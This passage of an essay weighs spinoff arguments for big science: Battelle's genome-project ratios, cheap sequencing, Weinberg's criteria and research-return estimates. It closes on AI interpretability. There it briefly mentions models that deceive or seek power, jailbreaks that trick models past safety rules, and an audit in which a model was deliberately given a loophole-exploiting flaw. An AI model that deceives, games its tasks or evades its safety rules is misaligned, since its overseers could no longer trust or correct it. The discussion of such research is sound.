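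President Obama made the ratio famous. In his February 2013 State of the Union address, according to the text that AIP published, he said that every dollar invested in mapping the genome had "returned $140 to our economy", and then mentioned research on mapping the brain. Morrow, in *The Payoff of Big Science*, notes that Obama soon proposed $100 million for a brain research program, with the promise of similar returns. A ratio that Battelle had calculated for a finished project was thus used to forecast the returns of a new one. Obama cited the ratio again in January 2015, attributing it to "one study", in remarks that The White House published. The U.S. Department of Energy also repeats it on its website, but adds that economists have questioned the model.

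### What economists objected to

Bruce Weinberg, an economist at Ohio State University (not the physicist who defended the Super Collider), gave the basic objection to the journal Nature. Drake's *What is the Human Genome Worth?* quotes him as saying that the study was conventional and reasonably done "for what it is", but counted costs as benefits. He said the people who sequenced the genome were "the costs of sequencing the genome." The denominator of Battelle's ratio is the $5.6 billion that the government spent, and the numerator includes the same $5.6 billion.

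The same problem affects private money on a larger scale. Battelle counted drug companies' research spending as output, although it is a cost until it produces drugs. In 2010 alone this spending came to $9.1 billion, which was 43 percent of the industry's direct output that year and more than the whole project had cost. In *Genomics Investment Boosts US Economy*, Cossins reports that critics of the 2013 update said Battelle ignored other sources of investment and so attributed too much to the government. He also quotes the economist Julia Lane, who called the figures "ridiculous".

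Levitan (2015), in *Obama Juices the Genome Numbers*, an article for FactCheck.org, pointed out two more omissions. Battelle left out what other countries paid toward the sequence. This flaw is less serious because Battelle also left out any benefits to the rest of the world, but American companies still used a sequence that foreign laboratories had helped to produce. More seriously, Battelle counted benefits up to 2010 but costs only up to 2003. The government spent more on genomics from 2004 to 2010 than on the project itself, and Battelle included the output from that later research among the benefits.

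The tax figures have similar weaknesses. Battelle reported that the industry generated $3.7 billion in federal taxes in 2010, nearly the cost of the project. But companies and their employees paid only $0.9 billion of that directly. The rest came from suppliers and from businesses where the employees of both spent their wages. Most of the people involved would have paid taxes in other jobs too. Battelle also compared taxes in 2010 dollars with a project cost of $3.8 billion that it had not adjusted for inflation.

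Battelle defended the study but conceded important limits. Martin Grueber, one of the researchers, said that an input-output model was the best way to get "a big-picture sense" of the project's effects. He acknowledged that the government could have spent the money on something else or reduced taxes, and said, "We weren't getting engaged in that discussion." A study that describes the size of an industry can reasonably leave out that question, but one that reports a return on investment cannot, since a return is only worth having if it is better than the alternatives. Simon Tripp, the main author, told The Scientist that it was impossible to attribute the whole industry to the project. He compared the project to the ARPANET, the military network that was fundamental to the Internet but not the source of all of it. The comparison is fair, but the figure of 141 dollars depends on attributing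 the whole industry to the project.

Tripp (2013) returned to the subject in *Exploring the Health, Scientific and Economic Value of Biomedical Research*, a set of slides for an NIH advisory board. He thought the genome study had worked partly because people in the industry agreed that the project was "foundational". He listed "sharing-out" credit among the many technologies that contribute to one product as a difficulty in measuring the effects of NIH research as a whole. The same difficulty applies to a sequencing machine, which needs lasers, enzymes, cameras and computers as well as a genome project.

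Barry Bozeman, a science-policy analyst at the University of Georgia, told Nature that such studies are hard to replicate and less persuasive to academics than to policy-makers, who like tangible numbers. He expected people who already wanted to expand research programs to find this study useful.

### The 2013 update

Two years later Battelle published an update, *Impact of Genomics on the US Economy* (2013). United for Medical Research, a coalition of universities, patient groups and companies that campaigns for more NIH funding, paid for it, and Life Technologies also contributed. Battelle's estimate of total output had risen to $965 billion. This was 178 times the project's own cost of $5.4 billion in 2012 dollars, and about 65 times the $14.5 billion the federal government had spent on all related genomics research up to 2012.

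These ratios describe the same genome and the same industry. The lower one is more consistent because it includes the later research on both sides of the division, and Levitan treated it as the replacement for Obama's. But many news reports led with 178. Others used the right cost, $14.5 billion, but misidentified what it had paid for. The Day's *Human Genome Project paid off in $966 billion life sciences boom* described it as the cost of the Human Genome Project, which had ended nine years before the last of that money was spent.

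The update also gives value added, which makes it possible to correct for double counting as well. Suppose a company buys $200,000 of parts and uses them to build a sequencing machine that it sells for $500,000. Output counts both sales, for a total of $700,000, while value added, like gross domestic product, counts only the $500,000 the machine is worth. Measured this way, Battelle's total falls from $965 billion to $462 billion, and to $117 billion if the effects of suppliers and of employees spending their wages are also excluded. Battelle published only the ratios of 141, 178 and 65; the others are calculated from its tables.

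| Benefit counted | Cost counted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Output to 2010, $796 billion | Project only, $5.6 billion | 141 to 1 |
| Output to 2010, $796 billion | All federal genomics to 2010, $12.9 billion | 62 to 1 |
| Output to 2012, $965 billion | Project only, $5.4 billion | 178 to 1 |
| Output to 2012, $965 billion | All federal genomics to 2012, $14.5 billion | about 65 to 1 |
| Value added to 2012, $462 billion | All federal genomics to 2012, $14.5 billion | 32 to 1 |
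| Direct value added to 2012, $117 billion | All federal genomics to 2012, $14.5 billion | 8 to 1 |

The ratio could rise from 141 to 178 without the project becoming a better investment, because the cost is fixed and the total output grows every year that the industry exists. The industry and its researchers generated $65 billion of output in 2012. Each further year at that level would add 12 to the ratio, which would have passed 300 by 2023 without any growth in annual output. Part of the rise also comes from a change in how Battelle adjusted for inflation. The project's cost fell from $5.6 billion in 2010 dollars to $5.4 billion in 2012 dollars, although prices had risen by about 5 percent. The new adjustment may be more accurate, but the old one would have given a ratio of around 160.

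Even 8 to 1 is not a return in the sense that economists use, because value added is mostly wages and profits that the same people could have earned in other work. The ratio also still credits federal research with the whole industry. Battelle's figures allow a rough estimate of what the project had to achieve to repay its cost. The genomics sector directly added $9.2 billion to the economy in 2012. If a tenth of that was a gain over what its workers and investors would otherwise have produced, each year by which the project brought the industry forward was worth about $0.9 billion, and the project would have repaid its $5.4 billion by bringing the industry forward about six years. That is possible, but the result is far below 141 dollars for every dollar. The tenth is only a guess, and the estimate leaves out benefits to patients.

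### Jobs or health

Robert Topel, an economist at the University of Chicago, thought that counting jobs and economic activity was a mistake. According to Fierce Biotech's *Report stirs debate over the true impact of the genomics revolution*, he said the question was what health benefits people had gained and would gain in future. Economic output doesn't measure those benefits, because an expensive treatment that fails raises output as much as one that works. This objection is more damaging to the genome project than it would be to Apollo, because the genome project was meant to improve health.

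Battelle partly agreed. In its 2011 study, it called the economic impact a "bonus" on top of the project's effects on knowledge and health, and warned that once somebody publishes such a number, people might judge a project only on its economic merits. More than half of the study describes uses of genomics in medicine, farming, forensics and other fields, but Battelle did not put a value on these uses, and people quoted the 141-dollar figure without mentioning them.

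Morrow argued that scientists had made many of the discoveries in Battelle's study years before the project released a rough draft in 2000, and that some products were already on sale. Battelle lists the breast cancer drug Herceptin among the medicines based on the genomics of tumours, but the drug had been on the American market since 1998. Battelle wrote that the genome's main effects on medicine might not yet have reached daily clinical practice.

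Others judged the medical results even more harshly. In 2010 The New York Times reported that geneticists were "almost back to square one" in knowing where to look for the causes of common diseases. The Washington Post opinion column *The triumph of genomic medicine is just beginning* replied that the Times had judged the project too soon, and cited a test that examines a fetus's DNA in a sample of the mother's blood. Switzerland Omics' *When sequencing became infrastructure* (2026) described the remaining difficulty as turning genomic data into accurate, usable decisions. According to MedCity News, Jerome Kassirer, a former editor of the New England Journal of Medicine, worried that the publicity around such figures could distort what the public expects of research.

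The health benefits would not have to be very large to justify the spending. If a year of healthy life is worth $100,000, a typical order of magnitude in health economics, genomics research would have to give Americans 145,000 more such years to be worth $14.5 billion, after subtracting the cost of tests and treatments. That is about four hours per person in a population of more than 300 million. It seems likely to us that genomics will eventually provide this much benefit, if it hasn't already. But nobody in this debate measured the health benefits, and some of them would have come without the project. A study mentioned in Nature found returns of $2.50 to $3 for every dollar spent on research and development, which is far below $178 but would still make most research an excellent investment.

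### Where cheap sequencing came from

The project's best by-product is cheap DNA sequencing. Laboratories can now read a whole human genome in a day, and they use sequencing to diagnose rare diseases, choose cancer drugs and trace outbreaks of infection. These benefits do not depend on Battelle's model, but the project was only one of several contributors to cheap sequencing.

Laboratories in the 1990s sequenced DNA with a method that Frederick Sanger had developed in 1977. It copies DNA into fragments of every possible length, and a machine sorts the fragments by size and reads a coloured label at the end of each one. The project needed far more sequence than anybody had produced before. Collins and Fink, in *The Human Genome Project*, wrote during the project that this demand had led to automated machines that made the work faster and cheaper, and to robots for repetitive tasks. According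 to Lander's figures, machines read about 25,000 bases a week in 1990 and 5 million in 2000. The project deserves more credit for this 200-fold improvement than for any other.

By 2011 a machine could read 250 billion bases a week, a further 50,000-fold improvement. Most of the gain came from a different technology, massively parallel sequencing, which reads huge numbers of short fragments at the same time. Schloss, Gibbs and colleagues (2020) report in *Cultivating DNA Sequencing Technology After the Human Genome Project* that the Sanger method was still dominant when the project ended in 2003. Several alternatives existed, but they were based on older ideas that nobody had fully developed.

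NHGRI then began a separate program of grants for cheaper sequencing, aiming for a $1,000 genome within ten years. Salisbury, who interviewed the program's director, Jeffery Schloss, for the business magazine Worth, puts the program's total spending at about $220 million. She reports that NHGRI had invested to some degree in every sequencing machine on the market. Sometimes it had paid the developers, and sometimes it had supported laboratories that got early access to a machine and helped improve it. The second kind of support is useful, but it gives NHGRI a much weaker claim to having produced the machine. In *The future of sequencing* (2014), the Stanford geneticists Greenleaf and Sidow also credit NHGRI with seeding much of the progress.

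Private companies brought the new machines to market. 454 Life Sciences introduced one in 2005, and Solexa, which Illumina later bought, followed in 2006. Solexa's method came from two chemists at the University of Cambridge, Shankar Balasubramanian and David Klenerman. *Gene editing in the context of an increasingly complex genome* reports that scientists used 454's machine to sequence James Watson's genome in two months for less than $1 million. The project helped prompt the competition to build such machines by showing that there was a market for them, but the inventors, the investors and the later grants also deserve some of the credit.

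The project also made the new machines far more useful by producing a reference sequence. The machines read fragments much shorter than the 700 or so bases that the Sanger method could handle, and it is hard to assemble a genome from such short pieces. Laboratories usually match the fragments to the project's sequence and look for differences. A government that had paid only for better machines would still have needed somebody to produce a reference sequence.

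How far the price of sequencing a genome fell depends on the starting price, and advocates tend to choose one that is too high. NHGRI put the average cost per genome at $4,905 in July 2014.

| Starting figure | Cost | Fall by July 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| All federal genomics spending, 1988–2012 | $14.5 billion | 3,000,000-fold |
| The whole project | $2.7 billion | 550,000-fold |
| One genome in 2001 | $100 million | 20,000-fold |
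| One genome with 2003 technology | up to $50 million | up to 10,000-fold |

The two larger falls come from comparing the cost of a research program with the price of a service. The Day made the first comparison, between "almost $15 billion" and about $1,000 for a genome in 2013. The two smaller falls are real and still very large.

A large fall in price does not produce an equally large benefit, because people buy much more at the new price than they would have at the old one. In 2015 Obama announced a study that would recruit a million volunteers. Sequencing all their genomes at the old price would have cost nearly $100 trillion, more than the whole world produced that year. Nobody would have paid that, so the fall in price can't be counted as a saving of almost $100 million on each person. Consumer surplus, Steinmueller's preferred measure, would give a far smaller figure. Calculating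 it would take information about what hospitals, drug companies and researchers would pay, and an estimate of how much later cheap machines would have arrived without the project, neither of which Battelle collected.

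## Should governments pay for the by-product directly?

When the Human Genome Project ended, NHGRI paid directly to develop cheaper sequencing, with grants that came to less than a tenth of the project's cost. The grants built on the project's work, but they are a fair example of the critics' argument. If the public wants the by-product, a project aimed at it should be cheaper, since a large program spends most of its money on something else. The 4gravitons blogger thinks that even if NASA had invented Velcro, somebody could probably have come up with it more cheaply without a space program.

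The objection gets weaker as the direct project becomes less likely to succeed. Suppose that a direct project costs D and succeeds with probability p, and that the large program yields the same by-product with probability q. Matching the program's expected result with direct projects would cost about

q × D / p.

This is the most that the by-product can add to the case for the program. If D is $100 million, p is 25 percent and q is 50 percent, the maximum is $200 million. If p is only 1 percent, because nobody would have known where to look, the maximum is $5 billion. People who reply to the objection mostly claim that p is tiny, or that nobody would ever have paid D.

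### Weinberg's criteria

Alvin Weinberg's *Criteria for Scientific Choice* (1963) is the best-known early version of the objection. Weinberg directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and is a different person from Steven Weinberg, who defended the Super Collider, and Bruce Weinberg, who criticised Battelle. American government spending on research and development had grown from $1.6 billion in 1950 to $14 billion in 1962. While budgets grew that fast, administrators could avoid choosing between fields of science, but Alvin Weinberg expected the growth to stop. He didn't trust panels of specialists to choose, because in such a panel "judge, jury, plaintiff, and defendant" are usually the same people.

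He proposed two internal criteria, which specialists can judge. Is the field ready for exploitation, and are its scientists competent? He thought these were not enough, since society does not owe support to a good scientist any more than to a good musician. So he added three external criteria:

- Technological merit: whether the research serves a technical aim that is itself worthwhile.
- Scientific merit: how much the field contributes to the sciences around it.
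- Social merit: how much it contributes to human welfare and values, including cooperation between countries.

Spinoffs have almost no place in this scheme. Weinberg admitted that technology sometimes comes unexpectedly from an unrelated science, but thought that most useful basic research could be traced at least roughly to a technical end. He called relying on "fallout from an entirely different field" to solve a technical problem "rather overrated".

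Weinberg then graded five fields. Molecular biology did best, with an A+ for scientific merit, and nuclear energy also did very well. He liked the people in the behavioural sciences but wasn't sure they knew how to attack their main problems. He rated high-energy physics poorly on all three external criteria, though he would have rated its social merit higher if East and West had built an accelerator together. He called its by-products "fairly considerable", mentioning very fast electronics and a method of focusing particle beams, but they did not change the grade. He worried most that the field took talented people who could have contributed more elsewhere. He had the same complaint about manned spaceflight, and asked whether a man on the Moon would bring the United States more prestige than solving the waterlogging of farmland in Pakistan's Indus Valley.

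Weinberg's own grades show how hard it is to pick technologies directly. He wrote that for a tenth of the effort going into manned spaceflight, the country could develop reactors within 10 or 15 years that would tap an almost unlimited store of uranium and thorium. More than 60 years later, such breeder reactors supply only a tiny share of the world's electricity. He had warned readers of his bias about nuclear energy, but the example matters because a government that pays for a technology directly can also fail to get it.

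Victor Weisskopf, who was running CERN, replied in *Two Open Letters*, an exchange with Weinberg that Physics Today printed in June 1964. He had every reason to cite by-products, but he defended his field without them. He accepted the three external criteria and even the low grade for technological merit, adding only that future generations might find some use for subnuclear phenomena. He objected to the grade for scientific merit. Protons and neutrons make up all matter, he argued, so their structure can't be remote from the rest of science, and relativity would have been worth even more than high-energy physics was costing, although most scientists don't need it. Weinberg answered that relativity had been cheap, and that he had no objection to cheap discoveries. He thought quantum mechanics was the better comparison. In 1926 the lack of a theory of the atom was holding up most of physical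 science, but in 1964 hardly any field was waiting for results from accelerators.

### Results that nobody could name in advance

Weinberg himself gave the best examples against his argument. Nobody could have guessed that nuclear magnetic resonance would become a tool chemists use to work out the structure of molecules, or that a chemical study of uranium would lead to nuclear energy. For discoveries like these, p in the formula above is close to zero, because no official would have known what to commission. The World Wide Web is probably another example.

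This is a good reply to anyone who wants to fund only projects with a stated use. It gives much less support to any particular large program, because that program's benefits are as unpredictable as those of other research. Webre thought the reasonable response to such uncertainty was to spread the money across many sciences, as an investor would, but the Super Collider would have more than doubled the share going to particle physics. Similarly, Weinberg was happy for society to support small-scale science that scored zero on every external criterion, as it supports artists, and wanted the criteria to apply only when the science became expensive.

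J. B. Adams of Culham, the British fusion laboratory, accepted the strongest form of the historical claim. In an essay in the anthology *Science, Public Policy and the Scientist Administrator*, he estimated that all the basic research ever done had cost barely as much as one year's growth in the output of the larger countries. He still thought it difficult to use such arguments to plan future spending, "however completely they justify research in the past". He wanted governments to treat basic research as part of scientific education, counting the active university scientists in each field and multiplying by the annual cost of keeping one working efficiently, about £30,000 in high-energy physics. Governments following this rule wouldn't have to guess about by-products, but they would give an expensive field more money per scientist whether or not that money would achieve more elsewhere.

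### Extreme demands and large orders

A large program may also create technology because it needs things that nobody sells. Webre gives the example of accelerator photographs, which people searched by eye for particle tracks in the early 1970s and computer programs searched later. A big laboratory has more reason than a small one to pay for such automation because it has far more photographs, and small laboratories can then copy it.

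But he also found that most technology from high-energy physics is next used in the following accelerator. Most of the by-products that left the laboratory did so only after somebody made "a concerted effort to develop the technology further for its own sake". If that is right, the public usually pays for a direct project anyway, and the program contributes a better starting point, which may be valuable but is worth less than the finished product.

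Webre's Appendix A, on the history of government technology programs, has the best evidence on whether a large public buyer can create an industry. He drew four lessons from it.

Agencies had the most success with technology they used themselves. The military needed computers for nuclear weapons, air defence and intelligence. It also needed integrated circuits for missiles, and NASA needed them for Apollo. The Department of Energy and the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, a federal body that subsidised substitutes for oil and natural gas, promoted technologies for private firms to use and had little success. Webre noted that health and agriculture were important exceptions.

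The government's share of the market also mattered. Federal agencies bought nearly all of the first few million integrated circuits, and from the 1940s to the early 1960s they were the first customers for almost every advance in computers.

Even then, no program produced a complex technology by itself. Each federal computer project, for example, tended to add one new element to the modern computer.

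The last lesson was that many promising lines of work failed. For at least ten years the government funded devices meant to do what integrated circuits eventually did, and Webre thought the vast majority of that money probably went to failures. Some failures still helped, such as the Navy's work on thin-film circuits, which failed overall but improved photolithography (the use of light to print patterns on a surface), a technique chip makers later needed.

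The Synthetic Fuels Corporation's record supports defenders of big programs. The government named a product and paid for it directly, and the corporation did worse than agencies that were just trying to get their own work done. An agency that has to use a device learns quickly whether it works, while one that promotes it to others may not. NHGRI's sequencing grants look like one of Webre's exceptions, though NHGRI also paid for a great deal of sequencing and so was partly a user.

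But the lesson supports public agencies buying what they need, not necessarily programs with distant goals. An air force that orders circuits for a missile meets both of Webre's conditions for success. A scientific program meets them only for the few things it buys in bulk. For the Super Collider these were magnets, and Webre did not expect even the magnet order to lead to many new uses. The other two lessons weaken the case for any single program, because it must share credit for its successes and an honest account must include the money spent on dead ends.

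### Talent and political money

Another reply is that the direct project would never get the money. Congress paid for a Moon landing but would not have spent as much on better electronics. A famous goal may also attract able people who would not have joined a program to improve cable.

The reply about money is partly right. If the money would otherwise have gone to highways or tax cuts, the by-products only have to be better than those, and comparing them with an ideal research budget is unfair. But it is hard to know which alternative Congress would have chosen. If it had chosen other research, there was plenty of good work to support in 1988, when the National Institutes of Health could fund only one-third of the new applications that had passed peer review.

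The reply about talent is weaker, because people who join one program leave another. Weinberg thought this was the main drawback of both high-energy physics and manned spaceflight. A reader of the 4gravitons blog suggested that some of Apollo's biggest spinoffs came from its closure, when mathematicians, engineers and computing experts had to find other work. That is only a blog comment, but if it is true, some of those people were more useful to the rest of the economy after they left. The reply works only if the goal draws people into science who would otherwise have done something else, and none of the studies of Apollo or the accelerators measured that.

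### The value of information

In their 1992 article on the payoffs from basic research, David, Mowery and Steinmueller rejected cost-benefit ratios altogether for such research. Webre summarized their reasons as they appeared in an earlier version, a 1988 paper on particle physics. Basic research produces information, which consumers never use directly. Firms use it, if at all, as one of many inputs to further research, so there is no separate stream of benefits to compare with the cost. A government that pays for only a quarter of the work on a theory of quarks may also get nothing it can use, so the return on an extra dollar depends on whether someone completes the theory.

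The three economists proposed asking what the information is worth to people searching for useful products. They treated research and development as a search, in which basic research narrows the field and applied research narrows it further. A negative finding then has value too, because it stops others from looking in the wrong place.

Suppose a company has ten candidate materials for a battery, only one of which will work, and each costs $20 million to develop and test. If it tries them in random order, it will need (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5 attempts on average, or $110 million. If a university group shows that five of the ten can't work, the average falls to 3 attempts, or $60 million. The finding is worth $50 million to this company, and $150 million in total if three companies are each running the same search, even though it has produced no product or sales.

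This is a better account of how research helps industry than a list of gadgets. It also explains why the benefit of a result depends so much on who else is working nearby, which is close to Weinberg's idea of scientific merit. But it does little to strengthen the case for particle physics. If the Super Collider had found no Higgs boson, the result would have saved theorists much effort, but no firm was choosing between products that depended on the answer. In a field like that, most of the near-term benefit would still have to come from building the equipment, as Steinmueller had suggested in 1986.

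Not all economists have followed the three in giving up ratios. Papadakis reported in *The Economic Impacts Of Public Science Can Be Measured* that she and Albert Link could produce cost-benefit estimates for two common results of work at federal laboratories, new businesses and new products. Florio and colleagues calculated a ratio for the whole Large Hadron Collider. *NSF Economic Impacts* (Schnell, Litovitz and colleagues, 2026), a review for the US National Science Foundation, still includes cost-benefit analysis among the methods for valuing discoveries. These positions are less opposed than they look, because a ratio can work for a new product with known customers, as in Papadakis's cases, while the collider's ratio depended on guesses about salaries and the value of knowledge.

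### The case against military spinoff

In *Beyond Spinoff*, Branscomb, Carter and colleagues (1992) applied the objection to the largest research program of all, American defence. For decades officials had assumed that technology would flow from military research and purchasing into civilian industry. According to Branscomb and colleagues, this seemed to be enough while American industry was far ahead of its foreign competitors. By 1992 it no longer was, and defence budgets were shrinking. They argued that spinoff had never been an effective way to improve commercial technology, and that direct support would cost less and do more.

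This is hard to reconcile with the history of computers, in which military buyers clearly mattered, but each view may be right about a different period. In the 1950s the military was most of the market for advanced electronics, so firms that served it were also developing what civilians would later buy. Once civilian customers outnumbered the military, its special requirements were more likely to pull engineers away from products that anyone else wanted. The poor record of the Synthetic Fuels Corporation is also a problem for the book's recommendation, because showing that spinoff is inefficient does not show that officials would choose commercial technologies well.

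Recent statistics offer some support for Branscomb and colleagues. Commenting on research by the economists Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens, ITIF (2024) reported that defence research had no significant effect on productivity in the wider economy. The explanation offered is that the results often don't reach the public quickly. But that estimate covers only research spending, and the military probably contributed to computers and circuits mainly through its purchases.

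### A high average return

The same research found a very large effect for all research except defence. *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) classified each significant change in the research budgets of five major federal agencies since the Second World War, then tracked innovation and business productivity for years afterwards. The December 2025 version puts the return on non-defence research at 140 to 210 percent.

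The calculation starts from an elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when the accumulated stock of research rises by 1 percent. If ε is the elasticity, Y is output and K is the stock of research, the yearly return on an extra dollar is

r = ε × Y / K.

In a simple example with invented numbers, the elasticity is 0.1, output is $10 trillion and the research stock is $600 billion. Adding 10 percent to the stock costs $60 billion and raises output by 1 percent, or $100 billion a year. The return is 100/60, or about 167 percent a year, before allowing for older knowledge going out of date.

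This is far better evidence than the old NASA ratios, because it starts from identified budget decisions and estimates the effect of the research, not of the spending. But the estimated return is much higher than the 20 to 50 percent that Martin and Tang cite from more than 30 years of studies of public research. The 2023 version of *The Returns to Government R&D* gave a range of 150 to 300 percent, and the top of the range has since fallen by almost a third. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2025), in *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, reply that their figures broadly agree with existing estimates of the return to society from private research, or from all research combined. They also calculate that fully funding the research authorised in the CHIPS and Science Act would raise American productivity by 0.2 to 0.4 percent after seven years or more. Even if the true return is half their estimate, the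 United States probably spends too little on civilian research.

None of this shows that a particular program earns the average. If 20 programs cost $1 billion each and together add $35 billion a year to output, their average return is 175 percent, but one program could have produced all of it. An advocate who credits each program with 175 percent repeats the Midwest Research Institute's mistake of crediting NASA with the average return on all American research. The average also includes gains that came from programs reaching their goals, and those gains are not spinoffs.

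A high average return on research can even count against a large program. If the Super Collider's $600 million a year had come out of other research earning 140 to 210 percent, each year of construction would have cost the country between $0.8 billion and $1.3 billion a year in lost output, until the knowledge that research would have produced went out of date. The collider would have needed an equally high return just to match the research it displaced. If the money had been new, the collider would have needed only to beat whatever taxpayers would have done with it. So a supporter who cites the average has to explain where the money is coming from.

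### Why scientists keep making the argument

The spinoff argument is surprisingly popular given how often critics have answered it. This is probably partly because, as the 4gravitons blogger suggests, physicists offer the public the sort of thing they would offer another scientist.

Incentives probably matter more. A laboratory that exaggerates its by-products may get its budget, while scientists in general bear any loss of trust. Committees also ask for evidence of by-products, as Congress did with fusion in 2015, and a director who says the benefits are unknown will look unprepared beside one who brings a list.

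The clearest damage so far has been among scientists. The claims about MRI turned Philip Anderson and other physicists publicly against the Super Collider's supporters. There is less evidence of damage outside science. In 1963 Weinberg warned that the public might tire of paying for science if the "implied promises" of big projects produced nothing very useful, and he thought a failed manned space program could hurt all of science. Apollo succeeded and NASA's budget still fell, so it is hard to tell disappointment from a change in priorities.

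Laboratories have made things worse by resisting measurement. Papadakis wrote that federal laboratories were "notoriously resistant" to pressure to document the economic effects of their work, citing the intangible nature of science as a key reason. That may be a good reason, but a laboratory can't easily use it after telling Congress how much its inventions are worth.

The spinoff argument can also change which research gets done. Martin and Tang point out that benefits may take decades to appear, so an early assessment records only the quick ones. If governments base policy on that assessment, they will favour research with short-term results. A program with a distant goal invites this kind of assessment when it asks for money on the strength of its near-term products, and its managers may come to prefer work that produces something to show at the next budget hearing. The 4gravitons blogger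 would rather scientists talk about where the science itself could lead, but admits that nobody can do a proper cost-benefit analysis of that either.

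## AI interpretability: the near-term uses claimed for a long-term program

Researchers who study the inner workings of AI systems also have a distant goal, and they point to uses that could come sooner. According to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years.

The AI systems that answer questions in a chat window are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers. Engineers do not choose these numbers themselves but set up a training process that adjusts them until the network does well at tasks such as predicting text. They can therefore read every number in the finished system and still not know why it gave a particular answer. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal parts and how they interact. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario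 Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compares such a system to a plant, whose grower sets the conditions but not the exact shape.

### What researchers look for inside a network

A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list in a series of steps called layers. Researchers look for features, which are patterns in the activations that correspond to a concept, and for circuits, which are chains of features that lead from one concept to another. In Amodei's example, a model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Dallas activates a feature for Texas, and the features for Texas and "capital" together activate one for Austin.

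Features are hard to find because most neurons, the network's basic units, respond to a mix of unrelated concepts. This happens because a network can hold more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. Researchers call this superposition.

A probe is a simple formula that predicts a fact about a text from a model's activations. Researchers collect examples with known answers and fit the formula to them. A linear probe calculates w · x + b, where x is the list of activations and w and b are the fitted numbers, and predicts yes if the result is above a threshold. One such probe uses the activations for an athlete's name to predict whether he plays basketball, like Jimmy Butler, or another sport, like the baseball player Steve Balboni.

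A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for features without labelled examples. It is a second, much simpler network that turns the activations x into a far longer list z, in which almost every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild the activations from that list:

z = f(xW₁ + b₁), x̂ = zW₂ + b₂.

The function f sets every entry below a threshold to zero. Training adjusts the other numbers to make this sum as small as possible:

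‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of entries in z that are not zero).

The first term penalises a poor copy, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. One SAE for Gemma 2, a model that Google lets anyone download, has about 131,000 features, of which about 114 are active at a time. One feature responds to mentions of living rooms. The SAE does not come with such descriptions, so researchers usually ask another AI system to write them.

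Activation steering changes what a model does by changing its activations while it runs. Researchers either add a multiple of a feature's direction v to the activations x, giving x + αv, or hold the feature at a high value. Anthropic did this with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the resulting model, "Golden Gate Claude", brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

### "MRI for AI"

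Anthropic's *Interpretability Dreams* (2023) presented the company's research on superposition as a foundation for much larger aspirations, and acknowledged that the path towards them had often been obscure. Two years later Amodei described a more definite goal, something like a brain scan for AI models that would have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive people or seek power. He would "bet strongly" that interpretability will reach this goal within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. Anthropic also aims for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

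Much of the work remains. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, which would mean the company had found at most about 3 percent of them. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), who come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and many other institutions, describe reverse-engineering a network as dividing it into parts, describing what each part does, and testing whether the descriptions are right. They think the field has unsolved problems at every step.

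Other researchers have an even more demanding goal. Leo Gao of OpenAI writes in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that the aim is "to fully understand how neural networks work", and he thinks reports of its death are exaggerated. Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind and helped found the field, is among those who have given up on it. In his interview with Wiblin, he said the most ambitious version of the program was probably dead because he saw no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

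A delay would do more harm here than in fusion research, where a late reactor would still be useful. Amodei thought AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as early as 2026 or 2027, and that it would be basically unacceptable to know nothing about how they worked. Some of the value of his proposed brain scan for AI models depends on having it before such systems are widely used.

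### The nearer uses that supporters claim

Most of the many uses Amodei claims for interpretability concern safety. These are not spinoffs, because safer AI is his goal for the research. Looking inside a model might reveal deception that nobody could detect by talking to it. It might also show what dangerous knowledge the model has and let developers block all "jailbreaks", which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. An early tool that does some of this partly achieves the program's goal.

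A few of Amodei's examples are closer to by-products. American lenders must explain their mortgage decisions, so they cannot use models that nobody understands. AI systems predict patterns in DNA and proteins that biologists struggle to interpret, and he cites recent papers in which interpretability helped. He suggests that neuroscientists could study artificial networks more easily than brains and apply some of the conclusions to brains. Anthropic also planned to use interpretability commercially, in industries that will pay for explanations, and he advised competitors who disliked this to invest in the research themselves.

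He does not estimate the value of any of these, and they take up little of the essay. He also acknowledges that the research had delivered little by 2025. He writes that even if researchers knew every concept and circuit in a model, it would be fair to ask, "So what?", and that there was "still a gap from abstract theory to practical value".

His best evidence that the gap was closing was an auditing exercise. One team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a habit of exploiting a loophole in its tasks, and several other teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. But Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher who worked on the exercise, later wrote that semantic search, which finds passages by meaning, had proved a good alternative, and that understanding a model's training data without looking inside the model was easier than he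 had realised.

Sharkey and colleagues write that researchers must solve many open problems before many of the practical benefits of interpretability arrive, so they promise few by-products along the way. Gao asks why anyone should try to understand networks if less ambitious approaches bring more immediate value. One of his answers is that a mechanistic explanation can show what is going on when several hypotheses fit the external evidence equally well.

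Researchers at Google DeepMind treated near-term usefulness as a test of their methods. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned in 2025 that if sparse autoencoders were ever going to help with ambitious tasks, "they should enable us to do something new today". Marks similarly thinks that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, rough interpretability should be useful already, and he doubts that an exhaustive, highly accurate version would be worth much more.

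The people in this group cite near-term uses mostly as evidence that the research is on the right track, so it matters whether the tools work better than simpler ones. None of them defends the program mainly by its by-products, the way Lederman's allies defended the Super Collider to Congress.

### Steering and detecting 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with about a dozen other methods on two Gemma 2 models. The researchers took 500 concepts from an existing list of SAE features and had an AI system write texts that did or did not express each one. They then tested every method on two tasks.

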